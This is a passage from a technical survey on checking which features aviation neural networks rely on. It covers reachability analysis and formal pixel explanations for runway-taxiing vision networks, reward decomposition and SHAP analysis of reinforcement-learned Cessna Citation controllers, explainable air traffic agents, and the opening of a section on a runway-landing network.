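They modelled a Cessna Caravan moving at a constant 5 m per second on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Its state consists of three numbers: the offset, the distance along the runway and the heading. The aircraft counts as off the runway once its offset reaches 10 m. For any state, the remaining margin is therefore

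l = 10 − |offset|

The value V of a starting state is the smallest margin between that moment and the end of the period studied. If V is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway at some point, and the starting state belongs to the tube.

Computing V by simulating a full run from every state would be slow. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in time instead. At the final moment, V equals the current margin. One short time step Δt earlier, it is

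V(state, t) = min( l(state), V(next state, t + Δt) )

The first term says how close the aircraft is to the edge now, and the second says how close it will get later. Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous-time version of this rule, which is a differential equation, on a grid:

1. They divide the offset, the distance along the runway and the heading into 101 values each, for 101 × 101 × 101 = 1,030,301 states.
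2. X-Plane draws the camera image for each state.
3. The network estimates the offset and heading from the image, and the control law turns the estimates into a turn rate.
4. The turn rate determines where the aircraft goes next from that state.
5. A solver applies the backward calculation to the whole grid and marks every state where V is zero or less.

The analysis saves time by drawing each image only once. Many possible paths pass through the same state, and the aircraft turns the same way there whichever path it took. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, and the researchers estimate that simulating a run from each state would have taken 67.5 days.

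The grid covers offsets up to 11 m and headings up to 28 degrees on either side, along 150 m of the runway. Its points are spaced 0.22 m apart in offset, 1.5 m along the runway and 0.56 degrees in heading. This method uses one image per grid point and interpolates between the points, whereas the proofs for the collision avoidance networks covered every point inside each cell. The tube is therefore an approximation, and the method can miss a failure that occurs only between grid points.

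From some starting positions and headings, the aircraft will cross the 10 m limit however good the network is. If it starts 9.5 m from the centreline with its nose pointing 28 degrees outwards, it covers the last half metre in about 0.2 seconds. Even with perfect estimates, the control law turns it at only about 20 degrees per second, or 4 degrees in that time.

The researchers therefore computed a second tube for a perfect estimator, which always outputs the true offset and heading. If a state is in the network's tube but not in this one, the failure is due to the vision system. The Berkeley team used true values for the same purpose, but only in scenes where it had already found a failure.

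The comparison showed that the network caused the most problems near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and facing outwards, the camera sees little of the runway, and the network's estimates become much worse. The network's tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, whereas the perfect estimator's tube was symmetrical. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees less of the runway when the aircraft is right of the centreline.

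### A side stripe mistaken for the centreline

For starts 110 m along the runway, the morning tube was unusually large, especially on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal picked one state in it, simulated the run and looked at the images. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, so the aircraft steered towards the marking and left the runway, much as in the worked example with the false stripe.

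They then covered the marking in the images with a patch the same colour as the runway and reran the simulation from the same state. This time the aircraft completed the taxi.

The failure alone would have been weak evidence that the marking was the cause. The network already did badly near the edges and on the right of the runway, so a poor view from that position could have been the cause. A person looking through the images might also have picked out the marking because it was conspicuous. The patch changed the marking but kept the start, the camera position and the time of day the same. If one of those had been enough to cause the failure, the aircraft should have left the runway again.

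The test shows that the marking was necessary for the failure from that state, but it may have misled the network only because the view was also poor. The successful run doesn't show that the network followed the centreline once the marking was gone. It could have used the runway's edge lines, also a valid cue, or something else that happened to work there.

It is less clear why the network responded to the marking. It may have learned that any long bright stripe on the tarmac is the centreline, a rule that would work well on images where the centreline is the only such stripe. If the training images were like that, the rule would be a shortcut in the usual sense, but the patch test cannot establish what they contained.

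The researchers found further evidence when they computed another tube for 9 pm. At 110 m, it was smaller than the morning one, and the state that had led the aircraft off the runway in the morning was now safe. This surprised them because vision systems usually do worse in the dark. The network did better at night because the marking was no longer visible to it.

But darkness changes the whole image, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the marking. The researchers took the night image from the same state and changed only the area around the marking, blending in different amounts of the morning image. The darker the marking, the smaller the error in the estimated offset. Removing the marking with a patch had already prevented the failure, and now restoring it in a night image made the estimate worse.

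Darkness was sometimes a disadvantage. At 190 m along the runway, the night tube was larger near the left edge. In one night run from there, the network could not detect the centreline and the aircraft left the runway, but it taxied successfully from the same start in the morning.

The marking failure was also easy to miss in random testing. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 simulations from random starting states to find it once. At that rate, 4,000 runs would include about 28 examples. If the network failed as often as the original TaxiNet did in the Berkeley tests, those 28 would be mixed in with nearly 1,800 failures.

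### Limits of changing a simulated scene

This kind of test covers only the factors that someone chose to vary. Fremont and colleagues varied six factors on one runway. Chakraborty and Bansal varied the aircraft's state along 150 m of a runway scene from another study, in the morning and at night. Even the chosen factors are hard to test in every combination. With ten steps for each of their five numerical factors and six cloud types, Fremont and colleagues would have needed 600,000 runs to cover every combination, and they did roughly 4,000.

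A much smaller taxiing network shows how an important factor can be left out. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained it on greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They ran 400 simulations with random starts, under four cloud conditions, between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline.

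They then searched for sequences of small changes to the images that would push the aircraft off the taxiway. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 3.5% of the full range was enough. The changes made the taxiway's edge lines hard to see. The aircraft also crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When they repeated the attack from different starting points, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway if it didn't.

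Real lighting is unlikely to produce exactly those pixel changes. Fremont and colleagues prefer to vary features such as time of day and weather, because the resulting failures could easily occur in the real world. But a later scene test could vary two ordinary features suggested by the attack: worn edge lines and gaps in the paint.

The simulator is another source of doubt. X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was above about 25%, so a tester who set it to 10% would have been testing a dry runway. Real shadows, wet tarmac and camera glare may differ from the simulated ones in less obvious ways. A failure in X-Plane is enough to show that the network can depend on the wrong thing, at least in simulated images, but a success is weak evidence about a real runway unless someone has compared the simulated images with real ones.

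Păsăreanu and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often each error occurred in a set of test images. This requires the images in operation to follow the same distribution as the test images. The calculated risk therefore doesn't account for a misleading stripe that is missing from the test set.

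The patch itself might also have affected the estimates, through its edges or its even colour, since a plain patch is an unusual sight on a runway. One control would be to place an identical patch on bare tarmac and leave the marking visible. If the aircraft still left the runway, the patch alone could not explain the success. Another would be to paint a similar stripe where there had been none and see whether the aircraft followed it. Chakraborty and Bansal report neither test, though their blending experiment makes it less likely that the patch was responsible.

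The same paper describes a less artificial change, tested on an indoor robot that drove into one particular wall. When that wall was given the colour of a different wall in the building, the network directed the robot to open floor. An image with a repainted wall is closer to what the robot might ordinarily see. The equivalent for the runway would be to use tarmac texture from a nearby stretch without a marking.

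Someone also has to suspect the right cause before they can test it by changing the scene. The reachability calculation found the unsafe states automatically, and such states could be used to train a detector that warns of failures during operation. But the researchers still had to look at the images to pick out the marking. A cue less visible than a painted stripe would be harder to find this way. A proof about which pixels can affect the output does not depend on a person spotting the cue.

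## A taxiing network tested by proving which pixels matter

VeriX, a tool from Stanford University, takes a network and one image and finds a set of pixels that provably holds the output steady. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested it in *VERIX* on handwritten digits, traffic signs and taxiway images. In this work and the later studies below, the researchers analysed networks on stored images, and no network steered a real or simulated aircraft.

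### The condition and the search

Let f(x) be the network's estimate for the image x, for example an offset of 3.9 m. VeriX splits the pixels into a set A that keeps its exact values and a set B that may change. A explains the estimate if the following holds for every image x′:

(x′ = x on A, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for each pixel i in B) ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the largest allowed change in a pixel's brightness, as a fraction of the full range, and δ is the tolerance in metres. The engineer chooses both. The condition has the same form as the sufficiency requirement for valid grounds, but it applies to pixels rather than features such as the centreline, and it covers small changes to one image rather than the whole operational design domain.

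The complete image always satisfies the condition, because then nothing can move. VeriX therefore looks for a small A:

1. It changes each pixel on its own, for instance to black, and ranks the pixels from least to most sensitive by how far the output moves.
2. It takes the next pixel, adds it to those already free, and asks a solver whether any combination of changes up to ε could move the output by more than δ.
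3. If the solver proves that none can, the pixel is irrelevant and stays free from then on.
4. If the solver finds such a combination, or cannot decide in time, the pixel is needed and goes back to its original value for good.

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5, and the network is linear:

f(x) = 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.8x₃ + 0.6x₄

The estimate is 4.2 m. Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.3 m. Turning pixel 1, 2, 3 or 4 black lowers the estimate by 2.5, 1, 0.4 or 0.3 m respectively, so VeriX tests pixel 4 first and pixel 1 last. In a linear network, the worst case is that every free pixel's value changes by 0.1 in the same direction, so this example needs no solver.

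| Pixel tested | Pixels free to move | Largest shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.06 m | irrelevant |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 0.14 m | irrelevant |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.34 m | needed |
| 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.64 m | needed |

The explanation is pixels 1 and 2. Testing the pixels in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 gives a different but equally valid explanation, pixels 1 and 4. Pixels 2 and 3 can together shift the estimate by only 0.28 m, so both count as irrelevant. Freeing pixel 4 as well would raise the possible shift to 0.34 m, so pixel 4 counts as needed, although it has less than a third of pixel 2's weight. Whether a pixel is needed therefore depends on which pixels VeriX has already set free.

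Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough guide to which of several valid explanations to trust. On one digit network, ranking pixels by sensitivity gave explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) see this approach as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method, partly developed at Airbus, instead bounds the joint effect of many pixels and frees them in batches.

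### Where the needed pixels lay

For the taxiing test, Wu and colleagues cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture and shrank the rest to a 27-by-54 greyscale image (1,458 pixels). They trained a small, fully connected network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to estimate the offset from the centreline. They then ran VeriX with ε set to 5%.

They published six images with their explanations. They report that the needed pixels lay mainly on the centreline and also traced the outline of a more distant line. In some images, the needed pixels also included a patch at the bottom middle, away from the white lines. The researchers think the network has to detect the absence of a centreline there as well as its presence elsewhere. They had seen something similar with digits, where a network classifying a "2" also needs some of the dark background to rule out a "0" or a "3".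 Their explanation is plausible, but a patch of tarmac that happened to correlate with certain offsets in the training images would also show up as needed.

The network was also unusually accurate on these six images, with errors of 0.02 to 0.20 m, compared with an average of 0.82 m on the test set. The images therefore show which pixels it relied on when it did well. A search for shortcuts would also need to include images where its estimates were poor.

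The paper gives no explanation sizes for the taxiing images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) later computed explanations for a convolutional taxiing network whose design the VeriX paper had also used. The explanations averaged 699 pixels, or 48% of the image. Painted lines presumably cover much less than that, so many of the needed pixels must lie elsewhere. This was a different network from the one in the six pictures, so the two results don't contradict each other, but "the network looks at the centreline" now seems too simple a summary.

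For the taxiing images, both groups show pictures of the needed pixels but don't measure how many fall on the lines, though this would be easy to do. Bassan and colleagues made a similar measurement for traffic signs, using existing annotations of where the sign was. They found 93% of the needed pixels inside the marked region, compared with 60% for Anchors, an explanation method without proofs.

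### How far the guarantee reaches

In the simulator tests, covering a side marking with a runway-coloured patch kept the aircraft on the runway. The patch would turn white pixels dark grey, a much larger change than 5% of the brightness range, so a VeriX proof at ε = 5% would not cover it. In an image without the marking, VeriX might prove that the tarmac in that spot is irrelevant, but a stripe painted there could still shift the estimate. In the four-pixel network, for example, pixels 3 and 4 are irrelevant at ε = 0.1, but turning both fully black would shift the estimate by 0.7 m.

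A new airport is further out of reach, because it changes every pixel at once, including those that the proof holds fixed.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ε is difficult. Almost every pixel counts as relevant if ε is too large, and almost none does if it is too small. For one handwritten "0", every pixel was irrelevant when ε was 1%. They therefore use a colour map to show how the irrelevant region grows as ε shrinks from 100% to 5%, and leave the user to pick a value that suits the application.

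The proof doesn't support their further claim that ε = 5% suggests the estimate will stay acceptable under modest changes, such as a change in brightness due to the weather. Weather also brightens or darkens the needed pixels, and the guarantee holds only while those keep their exact values. The solver marks a pixel as needed only after finding a change of at most 5% per pixel that pushes the estimate out of tolerance. A uniform change in brightness may be harmless, but showing that would take a separate proof.

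The same paper's comparison with Anchors has a related weakness, because the two methods were held to changes of different sizes. The researchers pasted other images over the parts of a picture that Anchors had left out of its explanation, which can change a pixel completely. After 1,000 such changes per picture, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations held up every time. The table lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure comes from its proofs, which cover changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

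Even when a needed pixel lies in the middle of the centreline, the VeriX map doesn't show how the network uses it. On an image with a single stripe, a network that follows any long bright stripe would produce much the same map as one that follows only the centreline. Images with two stripes would be more informative. But if the needed pixels covered both stripes, the network might be confusing them, or it might be measuring its distance from the runway's edge line, which is a valid cue. Testing these explanations would require changing the scene, and the map could suggest which object to change.

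*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that examines one particular mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as "60 kph". ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the output towards that mistake, then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without causing it. It therefore changes the important pixels, whereas VeriX keeps them fixed. On TaxiNet images, ViTaX picked out the white lines near the centre for small shifts in the output and features further ahead for larger ones. That could help an engineer who worries more about an error of several metres than about one of 30 cm, but the result is based on only a few example images.

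### Computing time

VeriX needs one solver check per pixel. With ε at 3%, explaining a taxiing image took 115 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 10 units each, and 387 seconds when those layers had 30 units each. On a small convolutional network it took 8,815 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours.

Bassan and colleagues cut this to 36 seconds for the same convolutional design. Their method merges internal units that behave alike into a smaller network and bounds the error this introduces. A set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method restores some of the merged units and tries again. This is about 250 times faster than VeriX's published time, but some of the difference may come from different hardware or settings.

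VeriX's developers sped it up by testing pixels in batches. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average time per explanation fell from 439 to 42 seconds for a convolutional digit network. A better ranking of pixels also reduced explanations for traffic signs from 569 to 355 pixels. The paper has no taxiing test, but on a digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. A sudden jump in size during taxiing might therefore warn of a bad estimate, if the explanation could be computed in time.

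These are all small networks. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, worked on a Boeing network of about 100,000 units that recognises vehicles and people in colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. They asked a solver whether any change up to ε, on all the pixels together, could alter the answer for each of 20 images:

| ε | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided after two hours |
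|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even at the smallest ε, a proof took 2,500 seconds on average. If VeriX ran one check of that length for each of the 65,025 pixels, it would need about five years to explain a single image. Checks with only a few free pixels would be quicker, and checking pixels in batches would save more time, but the total would have to fall a long way to be practical. Kouvaros and colleagues call scalability the biggest challenge to using this kind of proof in industry.

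### Patterns of internal units

Prophecy, the method Gopinath and colleagues used to extract rules from the on/off patterns of a collision avoidance network's units, also works on networks that take images as input. In *Case Study*, a paper hosted by NASA, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied it to a centreline-tracking network from an industrial partner. The network has the same number of layers and image size as the TaxiNet version that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied.

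Researchers ran 13,885 images through the network and called an estimate good if the offset was within 1 m of the truth and the heading within 5 degrees. Prophecy found 396 patterns for good estimates and 418 for bad ones, each covering at least 10 images. In one pattern, which covered 1,792 images, five particular units in the same layer are all off, and the offset is within 1 m.

To see what a pattern responds to, the researchers computed an attribution map for its units. For the five-unit pattern, the map highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, and domain experts agreed that the network should get the offset from there. An ordinary attribution map of the output highlighted most of the picture, so it was little help. Averaging the maps over consecutive images worked better than using a single image, as long as there were not too many images, since almost nothing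 stood out in an average over 236.

The researchers examined two scenes that shared one pattern for bad offset estimates. In the first, the map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which they think probably interfered with the estimate. In the second, it highlighted nothing, which they take to mean that the scene had no feature the network could use. Both explanations are guesses based on the map. A test like the one with the runway-coloured patch would have been a natural way to check the effect of the blue line, but the paper doesn't report one.

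The patterns for bad estimates were right more than 70% of the time on 2,777 new images, and those for good estimates were right more often. These patterns are useful for finding gaps in the training data. The evidence for them is statistical, though, because the solver could not handle this network's layers and units.

The researchers did obtain proofs for TinyNet, the network with 8-by-16-pixel images that Julian and colleagues had attacked with small brightness changes. They took runs of consecutive images that shared a pattern and noted the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the run. They used the solver to check whether the estimated offset stayed within 10 m for every image between those limits that matched the pattern. The solver proved this for 33 of 111 runs. They obtained no proofs when they chose runs without regard to patterns, so the network does seem to treat images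 with the same pattern similarly.

But an estimate within 10 m can still be wrong, and a network that always answered "zero" would pass. Kadron and colleagues chose this property because nobody knows the true offset for all the images between the limits, most of which did not come from a camera or simulator.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used proofs to find circuits inside a network. A circuit is a small group of internal components that gives nearly the same output as the whole network when all the other components are set to zero. Researchers usually check a circuit by trying it on sample inputs. For a TaxiNet network, this method produced circuits of about six filters almost instantly, but only 9.5% of them still matched the network under every small change to the inputs. When a solver checked each step, the circuits had about seven filters and took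 three minutes to find, and all of them passed this test. An explanation of a network's internal features can therefore fit every image tested and still fail on nearly identical ones.

### Concepts instead of pixels

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) accepts that a set of pixels can be a correct explanation but calls its interpretability "questionable". The paper instead proves explanations in terms of the internal features of networks that classify an image by comparing it with learned examples. Each proof guarantees that any image with a particular set of these features will get the same label. The method suits networks built this way, but TaxiNet is not one of them.

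A vision-language model, which learns from pictures and their captions, can be used to name the features of an ordinary network. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska, Păsăreanu and colleagues fitted a map from the internal features of an image classifier to those of CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space. An engineer can then write a rule in words, such as that an image labelled "truck" should score higher for "wheels" than for "ears", and a solver can check it. The researchers tested the idea on photographs of animals and vehicles.

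For a taxiing network, the rule might be that the estimate depends on "centreline" and not on "shadow" or "side stripe". The rule wouldn't have to define a centreline in pixels, but the check would be only as reliable as the fitted map and CLIP's ability to match these words to images. CLIP would have to distinguish a centreline from a side stripe, which at least one taxiing network failed to do. CLIP also uses shortcuts, such as the logo that misled a truck classifier built on it.

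## A reinforcement-learned flight controller explained through its rewards and inputs

The taxiing networks learned from images labelled with the aircraft's true position. Reinforcement learning uses no such labels. Instead, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

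A high total reward shows only that the controller does well by the designer's formula, in the designer's simulator. A reason for an action is valid here if it serves the designer's goal. If an action raises the reward only because of a quirk in the formula or the simulator, the controller has learned a kind of shortcut.

Two studies at Delft University of Technology used simulation to examine what learned controllers for the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, base their commands on. Neither study included flight tests. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, flew a related control law on a real Citation II, and it met its requirements in 16 of 21 trials. But that law stores what it learns in a few matrices instead of a neural network, so the flights are not evidence about the two networks discussed here.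 All three controllers are research prototypes.

### Splitting an action's value by goal

Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, trained a controller to follow a commanded pitch angle, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Twenty times a second, it changes the deflection of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft, by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 degrees. A positive change lowers the nose. The reward has three parts, all of them penalties:

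- tracking: the pitch error divided by 30 degrees, up to a maximum penalty of 1
- comfort: 0.3 whenever the load factor, which is about 1 g in level flight, is outside the range 0.7 to 1.3 g
- altitude: 0.6 whenever the aircraft is below 1,900 m.

An ordinary controller of this type learns a single value Q(s, a) for each action, its expected total reward, much like the values in the collision avoidance table. Reward decomposition learns a separate value for each goal and adds them up:

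Q(s, a) = Q_tracking(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_altitude(s, a)

The controller takes the action with the highest sum. Lemos used one network per goal and trained each towards this target:

Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a*)

Here r_c is the reward for goal c, γ is the discount as before, and a* is the action with the highest sum in the next situation, s′. Q_comfort therefore predicts the comfort penalties that will follow if the controller keeps pursuing all three goals rather than comfort alone. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces the idea to a 2017 method for faster learning, which other researchers proposed using for explanation in 2019.

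Suppose the aircraft is pitching down towards its commanded angle, the load factor is already at 0.7 g, and the three networks give these invented values:

| Action | Tracking | Comfort | Altitude | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the elevator | −40 | −2 | −1 | −43 |
| Lower the nose faster | −37 | −9 | −1.5 | −47.5 |
| Advantage of holding | −3 | +7 | +0.5 | +4.5 |

The controller holds the elevator, although this is worse for tracking, because the 7 points for comfort outweigh the 3 points against holding. Without the comfort points, it would have lowered the nose faster. This explanation of the choice is exact because the controller adds these numbers and compares the sums, but the numbers are estimates and can be wrong.

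### A good flight with a bad reason in it

In the first test, Lemos's controller followed the commanded pitch angle well except during the first four seconds, when following it would have broken the comfort limit. During those seconds it pitched down more slowly than commanded and kept the load factor at 0.7 g. The values at 2.5 seconds matched the pattern in the table, with comfort outweighing tracking.

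At 12 seconds, the aircraft briefly drifted from the commanded angle. The load factor was about 1 g, far from either limit, yet the comfort value decided the action. Lemos concludes that the comfort network had estimated the future penalties wrongly. The controller recovered within moments, so its overall tracking was barely affected, and it would probably have passed a test of tracking alone. A controller without the decomposition drifted in the same way, but its single value did not indicate the cause.

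Lemos inferred the error from the load factor. A more direct check would be to restart the simulation from that moment, try each action in turn and add up the comfort penalties that followed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that could also help by splitting each part of the value by when the reward is expected. An engineer could then see whether the comfort network was predicting a penalty in the next second or much later.

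In the second test, following the commanded angle would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 m. At 18.6 seconds the tracking value still determined the action, and the descent continued. At 20.6 seconds the altitude value determined it instead, and the controller began to pitch up. Once the aircraft had stopped descending, comfort again influenced many choices, even though the load factor was far from its limits.

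Over 25 training runs of each kind, controllers with and without the decomposition ended with about the same average reward, but training with three networks took almost three times as long. Lemos did not test the explanations with pilots. The method also needs a short list of possible actions, whereas most learned flight controllers output a continuous command.

A larger limitation is that the designer chooses the parts. If Lemos had merged comfort and altitude into one "safety" goal, the mistake at 12 seconds might have looked like reasonable caution.

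The parts can also hide a quirk in the reward. Training was unstable at first, so Lemos multiplied all three penalties by ten at altitudes of 1,915 m and above, so that training would emphasize tracking and comfort there. With a pitch error of 6 degrees and no comfort penalty, the controller loses 2 points per step at 1,916 m, 0.2 at 1,914 m and 0.8 at 1,899 m. By this formula, the controller is penalized less for breaking the altitude limit than for flying well above it with the same error.

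The controller stayed close to the 1,900 m limit in the second test. Lemos explains this as a compromise between altitude and tracking, which is plausible, but the tenfold drop in penalties below 1,915 m could also explain it. The decomposition can't separate the two explanations, because the benefit of the smaller penalties would show up as better tracking.

### Scoring the inputs

Reward decomposition shows which goal determined an action but not which inputs the controller used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) studies the inputs of a different Citation controller with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's earnings among its players, and SHAP likewise divides the elevator command among inputs such as pitch rate.

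To score an input, the method adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes when that input joins. It averages this change over every possible order. The output is then approximately a base value plus the scores:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + ...

The base value φ₀ is the average output over a set of background samples. The researchers used DeepSHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks.

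The scores depend on those background samples. As *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) points out, a trained controller has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing, so the method has to fill them in. Take a simple linear controller:

elevator = 0.8 × pitch rate − 1.2 × commanded pitch rate

Suppose the pitch rate is 3 degrees per second. Its score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 degrees of elevator if the pitch rate averages zero in the background samples, but zero if it averages 3, even though the controller and the instant being explained are the same. The slope is the same in both cases, because each extra degree per second raises the score by 0.8. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen based their main conclusion on slopes, so the choice of background affects it less than it would affect a ranking of the inputs. With a curved control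 law, the slope could also depend on the background.

### Straight lines near the stall

An earlier Delft thesis by van Zijl found linear relations between inputs and outputs in a learned Citation controller. These relations may have been linear only because the flying conditions were easy, and the aircraft behaves almost linearly in such conditions. So de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen trained the controller to follow a changing pitch rate close to the stall, where the wing starts to lose lift, and a changing roll rate while the aircraft flew with its nose pointed 13 degrees to one side of the airflow.

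The network has a single hidden layer of 10 units, and it keeps adjusting its weights in flight. SHAP assumes fixed weights, so the researchers picked stretches in which the weights varied by less than 10% of the largest one, and used the values from the middle of each stretch.

The scores fell almost on straight lines when plotted against the inputs, even near the stall. To check this, the researchers built a linear controller from the lines and compared its commands with the network's on the recorded flight data. The match was close for the roll manoeuvre but poor for both pitch manoeuvres. They suspected that even small changes in the weights mattered, so they split one pitch recording into 10 pieces and one cycle of the other into six, and repeated the analysis on each piece. The match improved, and the slopes differed from piece to piece. The lines bent slightly only during stall recovery.

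De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen describe the learned controller as an extreme case of gain scheduling, a conventional flight control method. Under gain scheduling, engineers design a set of linear controllers in advance, and the system switches between them as the flight condition changes.

One weakness of the comparison is that almost any smooth curve looks straight if cut into short enough pieces. Running the network with its weights frozen would show how much of the original mismatch came from changing weights and how much from curvature. The network's hidden units also respond almost linearly to small inputs, so its near-linear behaviour may partly reflect its design. Engineers can check each setting of a conventional schedule because it is fixed before flight, whereas this network's slopes depend on the data it has recently learned from.

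### How much a match with known practice is worth

A match with known practice is still useful evidence. Engineers know why a flight controller should lower the nose when the pitch rate rises (it damps the motion) and raise it when the commanded rate rises. The learned controller did both, though its reward contained only the tracking error. A quirk of the simulator would be unlikely to produce the right sign for several inputs at once. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) also takes it as evidence of physical grounding when a learned controller reproduces the logic of a classical one, but warns that "correlation is not mechanism". Engineers can also test an almost linear controller with established methods of stability analysis.

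Some inputs did not fit the pattern. A higher pitch angle made the controller raise the nose further, which looks destabilising, and the researchers could only suggest reasons. In the roll manoeuvre, the rudder responded to the yaw rate (how fast the nose swings left or right) in a way that would tend to increase it, and the yaw rate did grow slowly. The input scores helped to expose a gap in the reward, which covered errors in roll rate and sideways angle but not the yaw rate, so the controller was not directly rewarded for limiting it.

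A learned controller may contribute little to successful behaviour. The aircraft stalled several times during training and recovered, but it recovered in much the same way under a simple conventional controller. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen think the aircraft's natural stability probably explains the recoveries.

A controller can also be sound without resembling known practice. In preliminary results, a different learning method produced much less linear control laws that coped with many kinds of failure. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a learned controller for drones tended to act before a conflict arose, which the researchers linked to fewer knock-on conflicts than with analytical methods. Anyone who accepted only familiar strategies would have rejected this useful one. But unfamiliar strategies need more direct testing,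 because engineers have less experience to judge them by.

### Explaining learned air traffic agents

Researchers have also applied these methods to learned agents that direct other aircraft. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained one to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They scored each input by how much a small change in it would alter the value of the best action. In a sample flight, the scores for the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed the zone, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent was concentrating on safety.

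This is weak evidence, because the paper describes the zone in only one position. If the zone never moved during training, its coordinates were constants, and the agent could have learned a fixed detour without using them. A better test would be to move the zone and check whether the route moves with it.

*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) reports the largest recent quantitative result. The study used SHAP to show which aircraft most influenced an agent's decisions, maps to show where its chosen action changed, and agents that displayed whether they were following the route or avoiding another aircraft. In a test with 26 people from industry and research, understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, and trust rose by 0.22. All the agents ran in simulation.

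These figures measure how the explanations affected people, not whether the agents' reasons were valid. Trust should rise only if the agent deserves it, so a good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this for two agents that use rules and optimisation instead of learning. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. In one case, air traffic controllers objected that the marked aircraft had never mattered, because the gap was closing at only 12 knots. They could tell from this that the agent was too cautious.

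*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, found that air traffic controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the system's solution matched their own. So when a system makes a correct recommendation for a bad reason, experts who agree with it may not check the reasoning.

A wrong reward is even harder to spot. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of an agent trained in simulation on a model of London's airspace. It considers a reward that gives too little weight to a rare but critical danger. An agent trained on such a reward would be consistently wrong in ways that explanations alone might not reveal. An expert would have to compare the reward with the intended goals and test the agent in that rare situation.

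## A landing network split into runway features and image-style features

The inputs to the learned Citation controller have names, such as pitch rate, so an engineer can read a list of their scores and object to an entry. Pixels have no such names, so before anyone can judge whether an image-based network relies on the right features, they have to find out which of its internal features represent the runway's edges and which represent haze or the colour of the grass.

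Valentin and colleagues at Stanford University tried this in May 2026 on a network for runway landing. They split its internal activations into 512 components, sorted these by whether they occur equally often in images from four sources, and calculated how much the output depends on each kind. The group trained the network for this study and ran it only on stored, rendered images, so it has not steered an aircraft, even in simulation.

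### Locating four runway corners

The network takes an image of a runway and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners in that image. A conventional program that has the runway's surveyed coordinates can then work out where the camera must be. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, describe this step for an earlier network with the same task. The program searches for the camera position p and rotation R that minimise

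Σ ‖y_i − project(ξ_i, p, R)‖²

Here ξ_i is the real position of corner i, "project" gives the pixel where that corner would appear to a camera at p with rotation R, and y_i is the pixel where the network located it.

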